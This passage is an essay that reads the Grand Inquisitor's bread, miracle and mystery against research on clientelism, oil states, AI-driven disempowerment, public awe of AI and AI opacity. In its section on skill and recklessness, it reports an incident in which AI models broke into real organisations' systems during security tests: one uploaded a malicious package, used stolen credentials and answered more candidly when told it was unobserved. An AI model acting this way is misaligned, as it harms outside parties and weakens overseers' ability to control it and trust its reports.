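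A trial in north-east Brazil tested the outside option more directly. Many poor people in this dry region ask local politicians for water, medicine and treatment, and politicians tend to help those who support them, an exchange researchers call clientelism. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues worked with a Brazilian charity to build cisterns for randomly chosen households. Each cistern held up to 16,000 litres, so families who received one had less need to ask politicians for water.

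People in those households were 3 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for help, a fall of 17 percent. Among people who probably already had such a relationship with a politician, requests fell by 38 percent. To study votes, the researchers used results from electronic voting machines rather than people's own reports. They knew which machine each participant had used in the 2012 local elections, and they compared machines in the same polling place that had served different numbers of cistern recipients. They estimated that a cistern made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election.

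This is the best evidence for the fear mechanism, because the cisterns changed people's need for help but left the same politicians in place. Drought had the opposite effect, raising requests to politicians by 2.3 points when rainfall fell by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation. Voters who received water may also have had other reasons to support the mayor less, but Bobonis and colleagues found the effects concentrated among those who had been trading support for favours.

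Brazil has a secret ballot, but a politician can still punish disloyal voters because many people declare their support in public, with signs or at rallies. He can later refuse favours to those who backed his rival. This keeps p well above zero. A ruler who could observe how each person behaved would not need these declarations.

### Whether oil keeps rulers in power

The transfers in these studies were a small part of each country's economy, while the Inquisitor wants all the bread to pass through his hands. Some oil states come closer to that control because the government receives much of the nation's income directly. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy, partly because a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend freely on them, which weakens their demand for a say in how it rules.

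Haber and Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008). Most earlier studies had compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones, which differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records that go back to 1800, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. In the published version (2011), they argue that lasting differences between countries had misled earlier researchers. A country whose institutions were already weak, for example, might fail to develop other industries and so look dependent on oil.

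Ross then went back to the same data with Jørgen Juel Andersen. In *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012), they accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of oil profits in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the money.

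If *The Big Oil Change* is right, oil did little to keep autocrats in power while the profits went abroad, and began to protect them once the state could decide who got the money. That fits the idea that power comes from controlling distribution. But much else changed in those decades. Many countries without much oil became democracies after 1980, so the pattern may partly reflect whatever kept oil states from doing the same. Oil money also pays for police and soldiers, so comparisons between countries cannot easily show whether people obey because the state provides for them or because they fear violence.

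### Could AI make people unnecessary?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses oil states as a model for what AI could do. Governments and companies currently need people. A state that lives on taxes has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy, and a company has a reason to pay and train them. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, those who controlled it could draw their income from the machines. Like the rulers of an oil state, they would be tempted to neglect their people, because they could do so without becoming poorer. The paper predicts that automation on this scale would eliminate not just particular jobs but the economy's need for ordinary people.

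This would also change the Inquisitor's bargain. His subjects bake the bread he hands out, so they could ruin him by refusing to work. People who made nothing the ruler needed could not threaten him this way. In an automated economy, the ruler would own machines that made bread without human labor, much as the miracle of turning stones into bread would have done.

In the illustration, the loss of wages lowers O. A person who used to get 90 from her job might now get almost nothing without the ruler's provision, so the ruler could secure for 10 the same obedience that used to cost him 100. He also no longer needs her to work, fight or pay taxes, so he may ask only that she not interfere, which is easy for her. An AI economy could be a hundred times as rich and still give the ruler no selfish reason to feed people well. The Inquisitor says he would do it out of love for mankind, which is the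 part of his story that Alyosha refuses to believe.

One possible answer to this argument is that wages may not collapse, because people may go on wanting human teachers, nurses or priests, and because some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Drago himself discusses this kind of knowledge as an obstacle to automation in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Another answer is that people who own shares or land could live on the returns, which would keep their outside option high. But this helps only those who own enough, and most of the world's people own very little.

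A more general answer is that people in democracies can still vote, and could use their votes to claim a share before they lose their economic importance. Drago and Laine agree that good institutions matter but doubt that institutions alone would hold if everyone with power had an incentive to weaken them. They want to spread AI tools that people control themselves and that make human work more valuable. Drago co-founded a company that works on roughly this kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy.

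The comparison with oil supports them less than they might like. Haber and Menaldo argue that oil wealth does not make countries less democratic, and if they are right, the analogy is much weaker. If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage depends on who captures the income, which a society can still decide while its voters have power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one.

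### Dependence without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of influence that no ruler plans. Economies, governments and cultures respond to human wishes partly because they need people as workers, buyers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks. Each replacement may look sensible, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind its competitors. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in another, because people with less economic power have less influence over laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in catastrophe even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI system.

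The Inquisitor's theory fits this case poorly. His subjects tremble before someone who can refuse them bread, and they know how to please him. In a gradually disempowered society, a person might receive a comfortable income from a system that nobody really directs. She could lose it because a budget rule or a market changed, and obedience would not protect her.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and another gradual scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real weakness if the process takes decades. People losing their jobs could still vote for most of that time, and many could still strike, so they might well slow the technology or demand a share of its profits. Interrupting AI's progress would be harder if countries feared falling behind one another. *Gradual Disempowerment*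 does not treat this loss of power as inevitable, and its remedies include international coordination, regulation and ways of strengthening human influence.

### Who could withdraw the income?

An obvious response to both arguments is to give everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces. Debates about such plans often focus on how much each person should get, but the illustration suggests that it also matters who could stop the payments and whether they could cut off individual people.

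Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Everyone who qualifies receives the same amount, so campaigning against the governor doesn't reduce a resident's payment. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget shortfall, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the payments.

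Alaska's dividend is therefore insecure, but it would be a poor way to enforce obedience. A governor can cut it only for everyone, so one person's disobedience hardly changes the chance of a cut. The power to suspend individual payments would give him far more leverage, even if he never reduced the total. A ruler could still threaten a whole town or region and leave neighbours to police one another, so equal treatment gives much protection only if it covers the entire population.

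Proposals for sharing AI wealth differ on this point. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay a yearly tax in their own shares, landowners would pay one in money, and every adult citizen would receive some of both. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these ever became enormous. In 2024 Altman also suggested giving each person a share of an advanced AI system's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate.

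| Form of sharing | Who could stop it? | Could they single out one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly dividend set by law | The legislature or governor | Not while the law requires equal payments |
| Company shares that people own | The state, for future shares; it would have to seize those already given | Yes, but only by taking her property |
| A company's promise of windfall profits | The company, unless a court can enforce the promise | Yes, if whoever distributes the money may choose who gets it |
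| A share of computing capacity | Whoever runs the data centres | Yes, by closing her account |
| An AI model on a person's own computer | Nobody could easily recall the copy | Only by seizing the machine or cutting off its power |

The last row is closest to what Drago and Laine recommend, and it resembles the Brazilian cistern more than a monthly payment. Such a model would help its owner only if she could earn something with it, and she might not if much larger systems did the same work for less. Shares would give her an income without her having to compete with those systems. But she could sell them in a bad year and be left with nothing, so a plan might forbid her to sell.

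Most of these protections depend on a court or legislature that the provider has to obey. A law that makes payments equal and unconditional sets p at zero, but a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law. If he controlled the courts as well, he could cancel a person's shares almost as easily as stop her monthly payment.

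## Does a display of power win people's consciences?

The Inquisitor admits that a man will leave whoever feeds him to follow someone who has won his conscience. The first power he names for winning it is miracle. He argues from two Gospel scenes: the devil's proposal that Jesus leap from the temple and the taunts at the crucifixion.

### The leap and the cross

In the Inquisitor's retelling, the devil tells Christ to jump to find out whether he is the Son of God. The Inquisitor says Christ was right to refuse, because a single step would have meant that he had lost his faith in God, and he would have fallen to his death. The leap is therefore a strange example of a miracle that Christ withheld, since by the Inquisitor's own account no miracle would have happened.

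The Inquisitor objects to the example Christ set by refusing a miracle. Christ knew that books would record his refusal, and he hoped that people who read about it would also cling to God without asking for miracles. The Inquisitor thinks they can't do this. At the most painful moments of their lives, he says, people cannot rely only on "the free verdict of the heart". They seek "not so much God as the miraculous", so when they give up miracles they also give up God. They then invent new miracles and worship sorcery and witchcraft.

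At the crucifixion, people shouted that they would believe in Christ if he came down from the cross. According to the Inquisitor, Christ stayed there because he wanted people to love him freely, not with "the base raptures of the slave" before overwhelming power.

The Inquisitor's charge that Christ wronged people by withholding miracles depends on two claims. The first is that a visible miracle compels belief, since otherwise Christ had no means of compelling it to withhold. The second is that most people cannot believe without miracles. If they could, they would have lost nothing when he withheld them.

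A Pew Research Center survey from December 2017 offers some evidence on the second claim. It asked Americans whether they believed in psychics, astrology, reincarnation and spiritual energy in physical objects. About six in ten people with no religious affiliation believed in at least one of these, which fits the Inquisitor's prediction. But about the same share of Christians did too, although their religion already offers miracles, so these beliefs do not look like a substitute. Only about a fifth of atheists believed in any of them.

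### Belief after signs in John's Gospel

The Inquisitor assumes that faith based on a miracle cannot be free. Cassedy (2009) argues in *Who Says Miracles Can't Be the Basis for Faith?* that this assumption comes from Dostoevsky and has no support in the Gospels.

His main example is the wedding at Cana in John 2, where Jesus turns water into wine. John writes that Jesus performed this first sign and showed his glory, and that his disciples believed in him. The Greek verbs put these events in order, and the Russian Bible that Dostoevsky read uses *uverovat*, which means to begin to believe. In John 4, an official and his whole household begin to believe when he realizes that his son recovered at the very hour Jesus spoke. Near the end of the Gospel, John says he recorded Jesus's signs so that readers may come to believe.

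Cassedy asks why Jesus would have performed miracles if the belief that followed them were illegitimate. He also considers the Inquisitor's idea of freedom an anachronism. In the novel, a person's faith is free only if it begins entirely within him and the evidence is missing or contradicts it. Cassedy finds no such requirement in the New Testament. He notes that Dostoevsky quotes the Cana story later in the novel but stops before the verse in which the disciples believe.

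John's Gospel accepts belief that starts with a miracle but does not treat it as the best kind. Before healing the official's son, Jesus complains that people will not believe unless they see signs and wonders, and the father sets off for home trusting Jesus's word before he has any proof. At the end of John 2, many people in Jerusalem believe because of the signs, but Jesus does not entrust himself to them.

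Cassedy also accuses the Inquisitor of rewriting the taunts at the cross. Cassedy quotes Matthew 27:40, where passers-by tell Jesus to come down if he is the Son of God but do not promise to believe. Two verses later, the chief priests do promise to believe him if he comes down. The Inquisitor therefore has a good source for the offer, but none for Christ's reason for refusing it, because Jesus does not answer.

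Cassedy is right that the Gospels do not treat miracles as a kind of enslavement. They do not show miracles reliably winning people's loyalty, either. In John 6, Jesus feeds five thousand people, who then want to make him king by force, as the Inquisitor would have predicted. Jesus withdraws into the hills, and by the end of the chapter many followers have left because they find his teaching too hard. In John 11, Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead. Many witnesses believe in him, but some report him to the Pharisees. The chief priests do not dispute his miracles, but they plan to kill him because they fear that everyone will believe in him.

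### The crowd in Seville

The events in Seville count against the Inquisitor's theory even more directly. The people there recognise Christ before he has healed anyone, so their belief does not start with a miracle. The dead girl's mother then cries, "If it is Thou, raise my child!" Her plea resembles the demand made at the cross, but this time Christ grants it, and Ivan never suggests that the miracle takes away her freedom.

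Christ has just raised a child from the dead when the Inquisitor points at him, and the crowd makes way for the guards. Ivan explains that the Inquisitor's power has left the people "cowed into submission and trembling obedience". They bow to the ground before him, and he blesses them. That night he tells Christ that the people who kissed Christ's feet today will rush tomorrow to heap coals on the fire that burns him.

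If the Inquisitor is right, people who have seen a resurrection will help to burn the man who performed it. He could reply that they still believe in Christ inwardly and obey out of fear, much as some poor Ugandans seem to have supported the ruling party in public while preferring the opposition. But he has said that miracle can hold the conscience captive for ever, and a crowd whose conscience was captive to Christ's miracle should at least have hesitated to obey the guards.

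The Inquisitor could also reply that Christ never tried to use the miracle. Christ gives the crowd no orders and does not resist arrest. A ruler who had raised the child would have told the people what he wanted from them while they were still weeping. This is a better defence, but it makes miracle much less useful by itself, because the ruler would also need people to accept his right to give orders.

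Ivan invented this crowd, so its behaviour is not evidence about real people. It does show that Ivan, who also invented the Inquisitor's theory, found it natural to imagine people seeing a miracle and still yielding when the Inquisitor points his finger.

The Inquisitor also sees Christ raise the dead child. He never disputes that Christ can work miracles, but he still condemns him as the worst of heretics because he thinks Christ is wrong about what people need.

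### Power and goodness

A wonder shows what someone can do but little about what he wants. In Deuteronomy 13:1–3, Moses tells the Israelites not to listen to a prophet who urges them to serve other gods, even if the sign he announced happens, because God is testing whether they love him. They are to judge the prophet by what he asks of them. In Exodus, Pharaoh's magicians copy the first wonder Moses and his brother perform, turning their own staffs into snakes.

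In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan describes how late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished the orderly way God has acted from the far wider range of things he could do. This distinction left them with a frightening picture of unlimited power separated from virtue. Moynihan compares it with present-day fears about a superintelligence whose aims do not match human interests.

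Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her ruler is good, meaning that he cares about the people he rules, and a 0.4 chance that he is bad. The ruler then performs an astonishing feat. If good and bad rulers were equally likely to perform it, the chance that he is good stays at 0.6, and it would stay there even after a hundred such feats.

Now suppose she sees him do something that a good ruler would do with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The chance that he is good becomes

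(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

| What she sees | Probability if he is good | Probability if he is bad | Chance that he is good, starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feat that either kind would perform | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| A feat that bad rulers stage more often, to impress people | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Conduct much more common among good rulers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
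| The same conduct, once bad rulers have learned to copy it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

She does learn something about his power from the feat, and this may be a reason for alarm. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is bad, and the feat raises the chance she gives to his being overwhelmingly powerful from 10 percent to 90 percent, whether he is good or bad, then the chance that she has a bad ruler with overwhelming power rises from 4 percent to 36 percent. Her opinion of his character has not changed.

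A ruler's act is evidence of goodness only if a bad ruler would have to sacrifice something to do it or would not think of doing it. For example, he might obey a court he could safely ignore, or give people provisions he can never take back. His behaviour when he believes nobody is watching would be better evidence still, if people could find out about it. A merciful miracle is slightly better evidence than a leap from a temple, because a cruel ruler has less interest in healing a child. But he may well heal the child anyway if it requires no sacrifice and wins him a crowd.

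A display of power could be some evidence of goodness, because anyone clever enough to work wonders may also understand right and wrong better than other people. However, a ruler can understand what is good for people and still not care about it.

The Inquisitor himself makes the mistake of following the devil because of his intelligence, with no evidence that he wishes people well. The Inquisitor says that if a real miracle ever happened on earth, it happened on the day of the three temptations, and that "the statement of those three questions was itself the miracle". He thinks no human mind could have invented them, so he concludes that the devil's advice was sound.

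### Awe at machines

A feat can work as a miracle without being supernatural if the audience cannot explain it. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had stopped bringing his crew food. According to his son Ferdinand's biography, Columbus knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, and he told them that God would darken the moon in anger. When it darkened, they promised to feed him. He got his provisions, but nothing in the story suggests that he won their consciences.

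Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford described a modern version in *Enchanted Determinism* (2020). They argued that people often talk about deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, as if it were magic that nobody can explain but that can reliably detect the truth about people. In their view, talk of magic protects designers from having to answer for their systems, while institutions go on using those systems to classify people. They analysed how people talked about AI before chatbots became common, and did not measure how many members of the public were in awe of it.

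In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and measured how willing they were to use it. Across six studies of individuals, people who knew more about AI generally wanted to use it less. Most people they polled expected the opposite.

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Change for each extra correct answer |
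|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
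| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | The same preference, on tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
| The same panel, other half | The same preference, on tasks that do not (1–7) | +0.08 |

The tests had 17 or 25 questions. In the representative sample, someone with ten more correct answers would on average be one point less favourable to AI. A seventh study of 27 countries found that public enthusiasm for AI was about 6 percentage points lower where a measure of AI skills was twice as high. Adjusting for the countries' level of development reduced the difference to about 4 points.

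Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who cannot see how a machine could write a funny story without a sense of humour. In the representative sample, people who knew less about AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and in another study they felt more awe. The results from the consumer panel fit this explanation, because the pattern reversed for tasks such as checking facts, which people do not think need human qualities.

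The link between low knowledge of AI and preference for it has stronger statistical support than the claim that belief in AI's magic explains the link. In the representative sample, this belief accounted for only about 10 to 30 percent of the link. In the study that also measured awe, the link was smaller, and belief in magic and feelings of awe together accounted for at least half of it. The researchers measured people's knowledge but did not try to change it, so they cannot say whether teaching people about AI would reduce its appeal.

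People who knew less about AI wanted it even though they were more afraid of its effects on humanity. Separate surveys found that they also considered it less ethical and no more capable. The Inquisitor says that people seek the miraculous more than they seek God, and these participants similarly seem to have wanted something wonderful without being convinced that it was good. But they were only choosing who should come up with a recipe or recommend a romantic partner, not whether to let an AI decide what was right.

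Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study of past use and found that its result depended heavily on the type of tool. The link was strong for image generators, website builders and other tools that most participants had never used. The estimated chance that a person had never used such a tool rose from 50 percent among those who knew very little about AI to 82 percent among those who knew a great deal. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27 to 35 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, although the link became significant with the original study's statistical controls. Awe may matter most when a tool is new, but Inouzhe Valdes did not test that explanation.

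Other studies have found different patterns. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people who considered themselves experts on AI had more trust in the performance and morality of language models. But they rated their own expertise, whereas Tully and colleagues gave a test, and people who like AI may think they know more about it. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people who understood the ethics of AI were less willing to accept its use, while people who often used generative AI were more willing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, found that more educated people tend to view AI more positively and that the evidence on AI literacy is mixed.

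Researchers had claimed that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept decisions by AI, partly because it makes them feel small. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2024 replication that found practically no correlation (0.00 to 0.03).

### Does trust spread from one ability to another?

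A ruler who relies on miracle needs people who admire what he can do to trust him on other matters. An AI that proves a famous theorem has shown that it can do mathematics, but such a ruler would want people to conclude that the AI should also run the courts.

People tend to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw how a person or AI had done on one task and guessed how the same person or AI would do on another. They guessed well for people but poorly for language models.

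These experiments concern competence, but a ruler who wants people's consciences also needs them to believe in his honesty and goodwill. Mao, Shi and colleagues came closer to testing this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (July 2026). They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also listed the topics and checked the facts. Seeing all three functions convinced people that the assistant could do more things, but had no reliable effect on how much they trusted its ability, integrity or benevolence.

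Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent also trusted it more. Perceived intelligence had a correlation of 0.65 with trust in its ability, 0.49 with trust in its integrity and 0.36 with trust in its benevolence, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Seeming intelligent may have made the assistant seem better-intentioned, but people who liked it could also have rated it highly on everything. On average, participants rated its ability at 5.4 out of 7 and its benevolence at only 4.1, so they distinguished between the two. The assistant only showed a fact-check beside a Reddit post, and a much more impressive feat, such as an apparent miracle, might have a larger effect.

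People may also take an AI's good intentions for granted because they assume it thinks as they do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make choices about money and then predict what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, would choose on a person's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus.

| Choice | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
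|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens out of 100 staked on a risky bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a game that rewards betrayal | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also expected the AI to share their own tastes, and those who had used AI more did not predict its choices any better. The AI was more generous than people expected when giving money away, but much less cooperative than they expected in the game, so they were not simply overestimating its goodness.

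He and his colleagues work out how this affects when people let an AI choose for them. Suppose the AI always picks what would suit the average person, and the harm to someone with different tastes grows with the square of the difference. If that person believes the AI's choices lie a fraction ρ of the way from the average towards her own tastes, she expects only (1 − ρ)² of the true harm. On the problems about risk and patience, the estimates of ρ ran from 0.37 to 0.46. With ρ at 0.4, she expects just 36 percent of the harm, so she will let the AI choose for her too often. People made similar assumptions about other people, so this mistake does not require awe of machines.

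A few people treat an AI's output as beyond suspicion. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how users respond to manipulative chatbots. One participant, who knew little about AI, called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact" and saw no room for deception in it. The Inquisitor would find this participant easy to rule, but only a few others in the study reacted similarly.

### Skill and recklessness in the same system

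A case from 2026 shows an AI system combining impressive skill with bad conduct. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were instructed to find hidden information on a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

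One model, Claude Mythos 5, found a way to register an account on the main public store of Python software and uploaded a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly stated that this was a simulation, despite strong evidence otherwise. Anthropic judged its conduct reckless and its reasoning biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. The tests ran with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

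Another model of about the same capability also broke into outside systems, but it stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the test, it usually kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

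Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 about what it had done. The model was more willing to admit it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

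## How does mystery make people obey what they cannot check?

Mystery, the Inquisitor's second power, needs no display. People must follow it "blindly, even against their conscience". A patient follows her doctor blindly when she takes a pill without knowing how it works. She would also be going against her conscience if she did something she thought wrong on his instructions because she didn't understand medicine. Patients usually keep their own judgement of right and wrong when they trust a doctor, but the Inquisitor wants people to give up that judgement too.

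### The right to preach a mystery

The Inquisitor claims the right to preach a mystery because, if Christ came only for the strong, that is a mystery too. This does not follow. He never shows that Christ came only for the strong, and in Matthew 11 Jesus invites everyone who is weary and heavily burdened. The Inquisitor also changes the meaning of "mystery". At first it is something that nobody understands, including him, but it becomes a doctrine that the rulers understand, privately disbelieve, and require everyone else to obey. Even a real mystery would not entitle anybody to give orders. If no one knows why God made some people too weak for freedom, the Church does not know either, so the mystery is a poor reason to trust it with other people's consciences.

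A weaker version of the argument does work. Many Christians accept things they cannot explain, such as why God lets children suffer, so they cannot reject the Church's teaching merely because it is hard to explain. They can still reject it because it is false or because obeying it would mean doing wrong.

### The teaching and the secret

*Taina* can mean either a mystery or a secret, so translators have to choose. When the Inquisitor confesses that the Church works with the devil, Constance Garnett has him call this "our mystery", while Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky's 1990 translation has "our secret". "Secret" is more natural English, because he is admitting to a hidden fact, but "mystery" lets the reader see that he is repeating the word he used a moment earlier for what the Church preaches.

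The rulers teach everyone that there is a reward in heaven and that any sin committed with permission will be forgiven, but they keep secret that they follow the devil and expect nothing beyond the grave. A Church that preached doctrines nobody understood, and sincerely believed them all, would have a mystery without a secret. Zosima, the novel's saintly elder, speaks of mystery in roughly this way, as something to revere.

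The Inquisitor needs the secret because his teaching is a lie. The teaching also protects the secret, because people who have learned not to expect reasons will not ask for the ones he is hiding.

The cardinal also foresees that the beast will crawl to the Church and lick its feet. The rulers will then sit on the beast and raise a cup with "Mystery" written on it. The image comes from Revelation 17, where a woman in purple and scarlet rides a beast with seven heads and holds a golden cup full of abominations. There the word is on her forehead, as part of a name that continues "Babylon the Great". Protestants had long identified her with papal Rome, so the cardinal is accepting his enemies' hostile description of his Church.

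The Inquisitor also knows how the chapter in Revelation ends, with the beast and ten kings turning on the woman, stripping her and burning her. He says the weak will do this instead, which makes it a popular uprising against the people who kept the mystery. He is not worried, because he plans to point to the millions he has made happy and dare Christ to judge him. But his mystery has to stay hidden permanently, whereas the one in Revelation is meant to be revealed. The angel tells John almost at once that the woman is the great city that rules over the kings of the earth.

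### Kings and their mysteries

Real governments have claimed mysteries of their own. In *Mysteries of State*, the historian Ernst Kantorowicz (1955) traced the idea from the Church to the absolute monarchs of early modern Europe. An important link was a late Roman law that made it a kind of sacrilege to dispute the emperor's judgement or to doubt whether a man he had appointed deserved his post. Sicilian kings copied the law in the Middle Ages, and Church lawyers applied it to the Pope.

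James I of England took up the same idea. In a proclamation of 1610 he complained that people now pried into everything, from the highest mysteries of God to the deepest secrets of kings. In 1616 he told the court of Star Chamber that subjects may no more dispute what a king can do than what God can do. Kantorowicz describes the resulting doctrine as a belief that government is a mystery which only the king and his officials can administer, with the king as a sort of high priest. Under it, their official acts were valid even if the men were unworthy.

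Like the Inquisitor, James used "mystery" to mean several things. It could mean the sacred nature of royal power, which he willingly preached about. It could also mean a plan he wanted to keep secret, as when he forbade the House of Commons to meddle in mysteries of state to stop it discussing his son's proposed Spanish marriage. And he told the judges that the common law was "a mystery and skill" best known to themselves, using the word in its old sense of a trade that outsiders have not learned. By shifting between these meanings, a ruler can treat a political question, such as whom his son should marry, as if it were blasphemy.

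James did not get the obedience he wanted. He depended on the Commons for money, and its members kept debating his affairs. Calling a policy a mystery does little to secure obedience when the audience doubts that the speaker has special insight.

### Why obscurity can persuade

Mystery is useful to a ruler because people often take seriously what they cannot follow, instead of ignoring it. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explains why they often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

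Listeners normally assume that what a speaker says is worth the effort of understanding. When an ordinary speaker is obscure, they soon drop this assumption and blame him. When he has a great reputation, they are more likely to suppose that the effort will be worthwhile, so they take the difficulty as a sign of depth. They look for an interpretation good enough to deserve his reputation, and if they find none, they blame themselves. This can spread through a whole group, because each admirer takes the others' admiration as evidence without knowing that they have not understood the speaker either.

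The philosopher John Searle used to say that Michel Foucault had told him at least ten percent of a book had to be incomprehensible, or people in France would not think it deep. Searle later asked the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu whether this was true, and Bourdieu said the figure was closer to twenty percent.

Experiments give the idea some support. In *The Einstein Effect* (2022), Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries a passage of meaningless but impressive-sounding prose, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual guru. People generally found the nonsense more credible when it was attributed to the scientist. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge summaries of research papers, some of which included an irrelevant equation he had added. On average, the equation raised participants'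 opinion of the work, but not the opinion of those trained in mathematics, science or technology.

The exception suggests that the effect depends on what the audience knows. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which include checking who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. An obscure message passes the second check because nobody can tell whether it fits, which leaves only the check on the speaker. Obscurity therefore works best for somebody who already has a reputation.

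Mystery therefore cannot easily start a regime, but it can protect and enlarge a reputation that came from somewhere else, perhaps from the bread or the miracles. Raising people's opinion of a text is also very different from making them act against their conscience, which none of these experiments tried to do.

### From Latin to mathematics

In *Magical Mystery Tour* (Kenyon Review, 2014), the physician and writer Amit Majmudar argues that science has inherited the Inquisitor's powers from the Church. Priests once held a monopoly on mystery because few other people could read, and the scriptures were often in a dead language. Cheap books and translations ended that monopoly. Majmudar thinks higher mathematics now has the role Latin once had, and will never become common knowledge because most people, himself included, cannot master it. A diagram of how cells release energy chemically is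 as baffling to most people today as a page of the Bible was to a peasant.

As a test, Majmudar suggests that religion should be strongest where literacy and modern medicine are scarce. His example is Ghana, which came first in a survey of religious belief and ranked 178th of 194 countries in literacy. It had 15 doctors for every 100,000 people, compared with 240 in the United States. He admits this is only an association. One country is weak evidence, and richer countries differ from Ghana in many other ways that could affect religion.

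A text that is hard to read is also different from one that people are forbidden to read. In 1559 the Spanish Inquisition banned the Bible in Spanish, so a shopkeeper in Seville who wanted to check what his priest told him risked arrest. By contrast, First Things' *The Three Fausts* says that many people fail to understand science, but "absolutely no one, is debarred from trying to do so". Majmudar could answer that this freedom is of little use to someone who could never follow the mathematics. But she still benefits if others can follow it, because thousands of people with no obligation to the author can check a published result, and some of them would like to prove him wrong.

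### Three sources of opacity in AI

The sociologist Jenna Burrell made a similar distinction for computer systems in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). She identified three sources of opacity, which means that people affected by a decision cannot inspect or follow how it was made. The sources are deliberate secrecy by a company or state, lack of training, since most people cannot read computer code, and the complexity of machine learning. A programmer with full access to a spam filter can read the weight it gives to every word, but thousands of small weights added together do not give a reason that a person would recognise.

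| Source of opacity | Counterpart in the speech or its history | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | The rulers' pact with the devil | Disclosure, leaks, outside inspection |
| Lack of training | Scripture in Latin | Education, translation, independent experts |
| Inherent complexity | None | New methods for studying the system, or a simpler system |

Companies have kept their methods secret even in mathematics, where openness is the custom. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that commercial interest often leads people working on AI proofs to "retreat behind closed doors".

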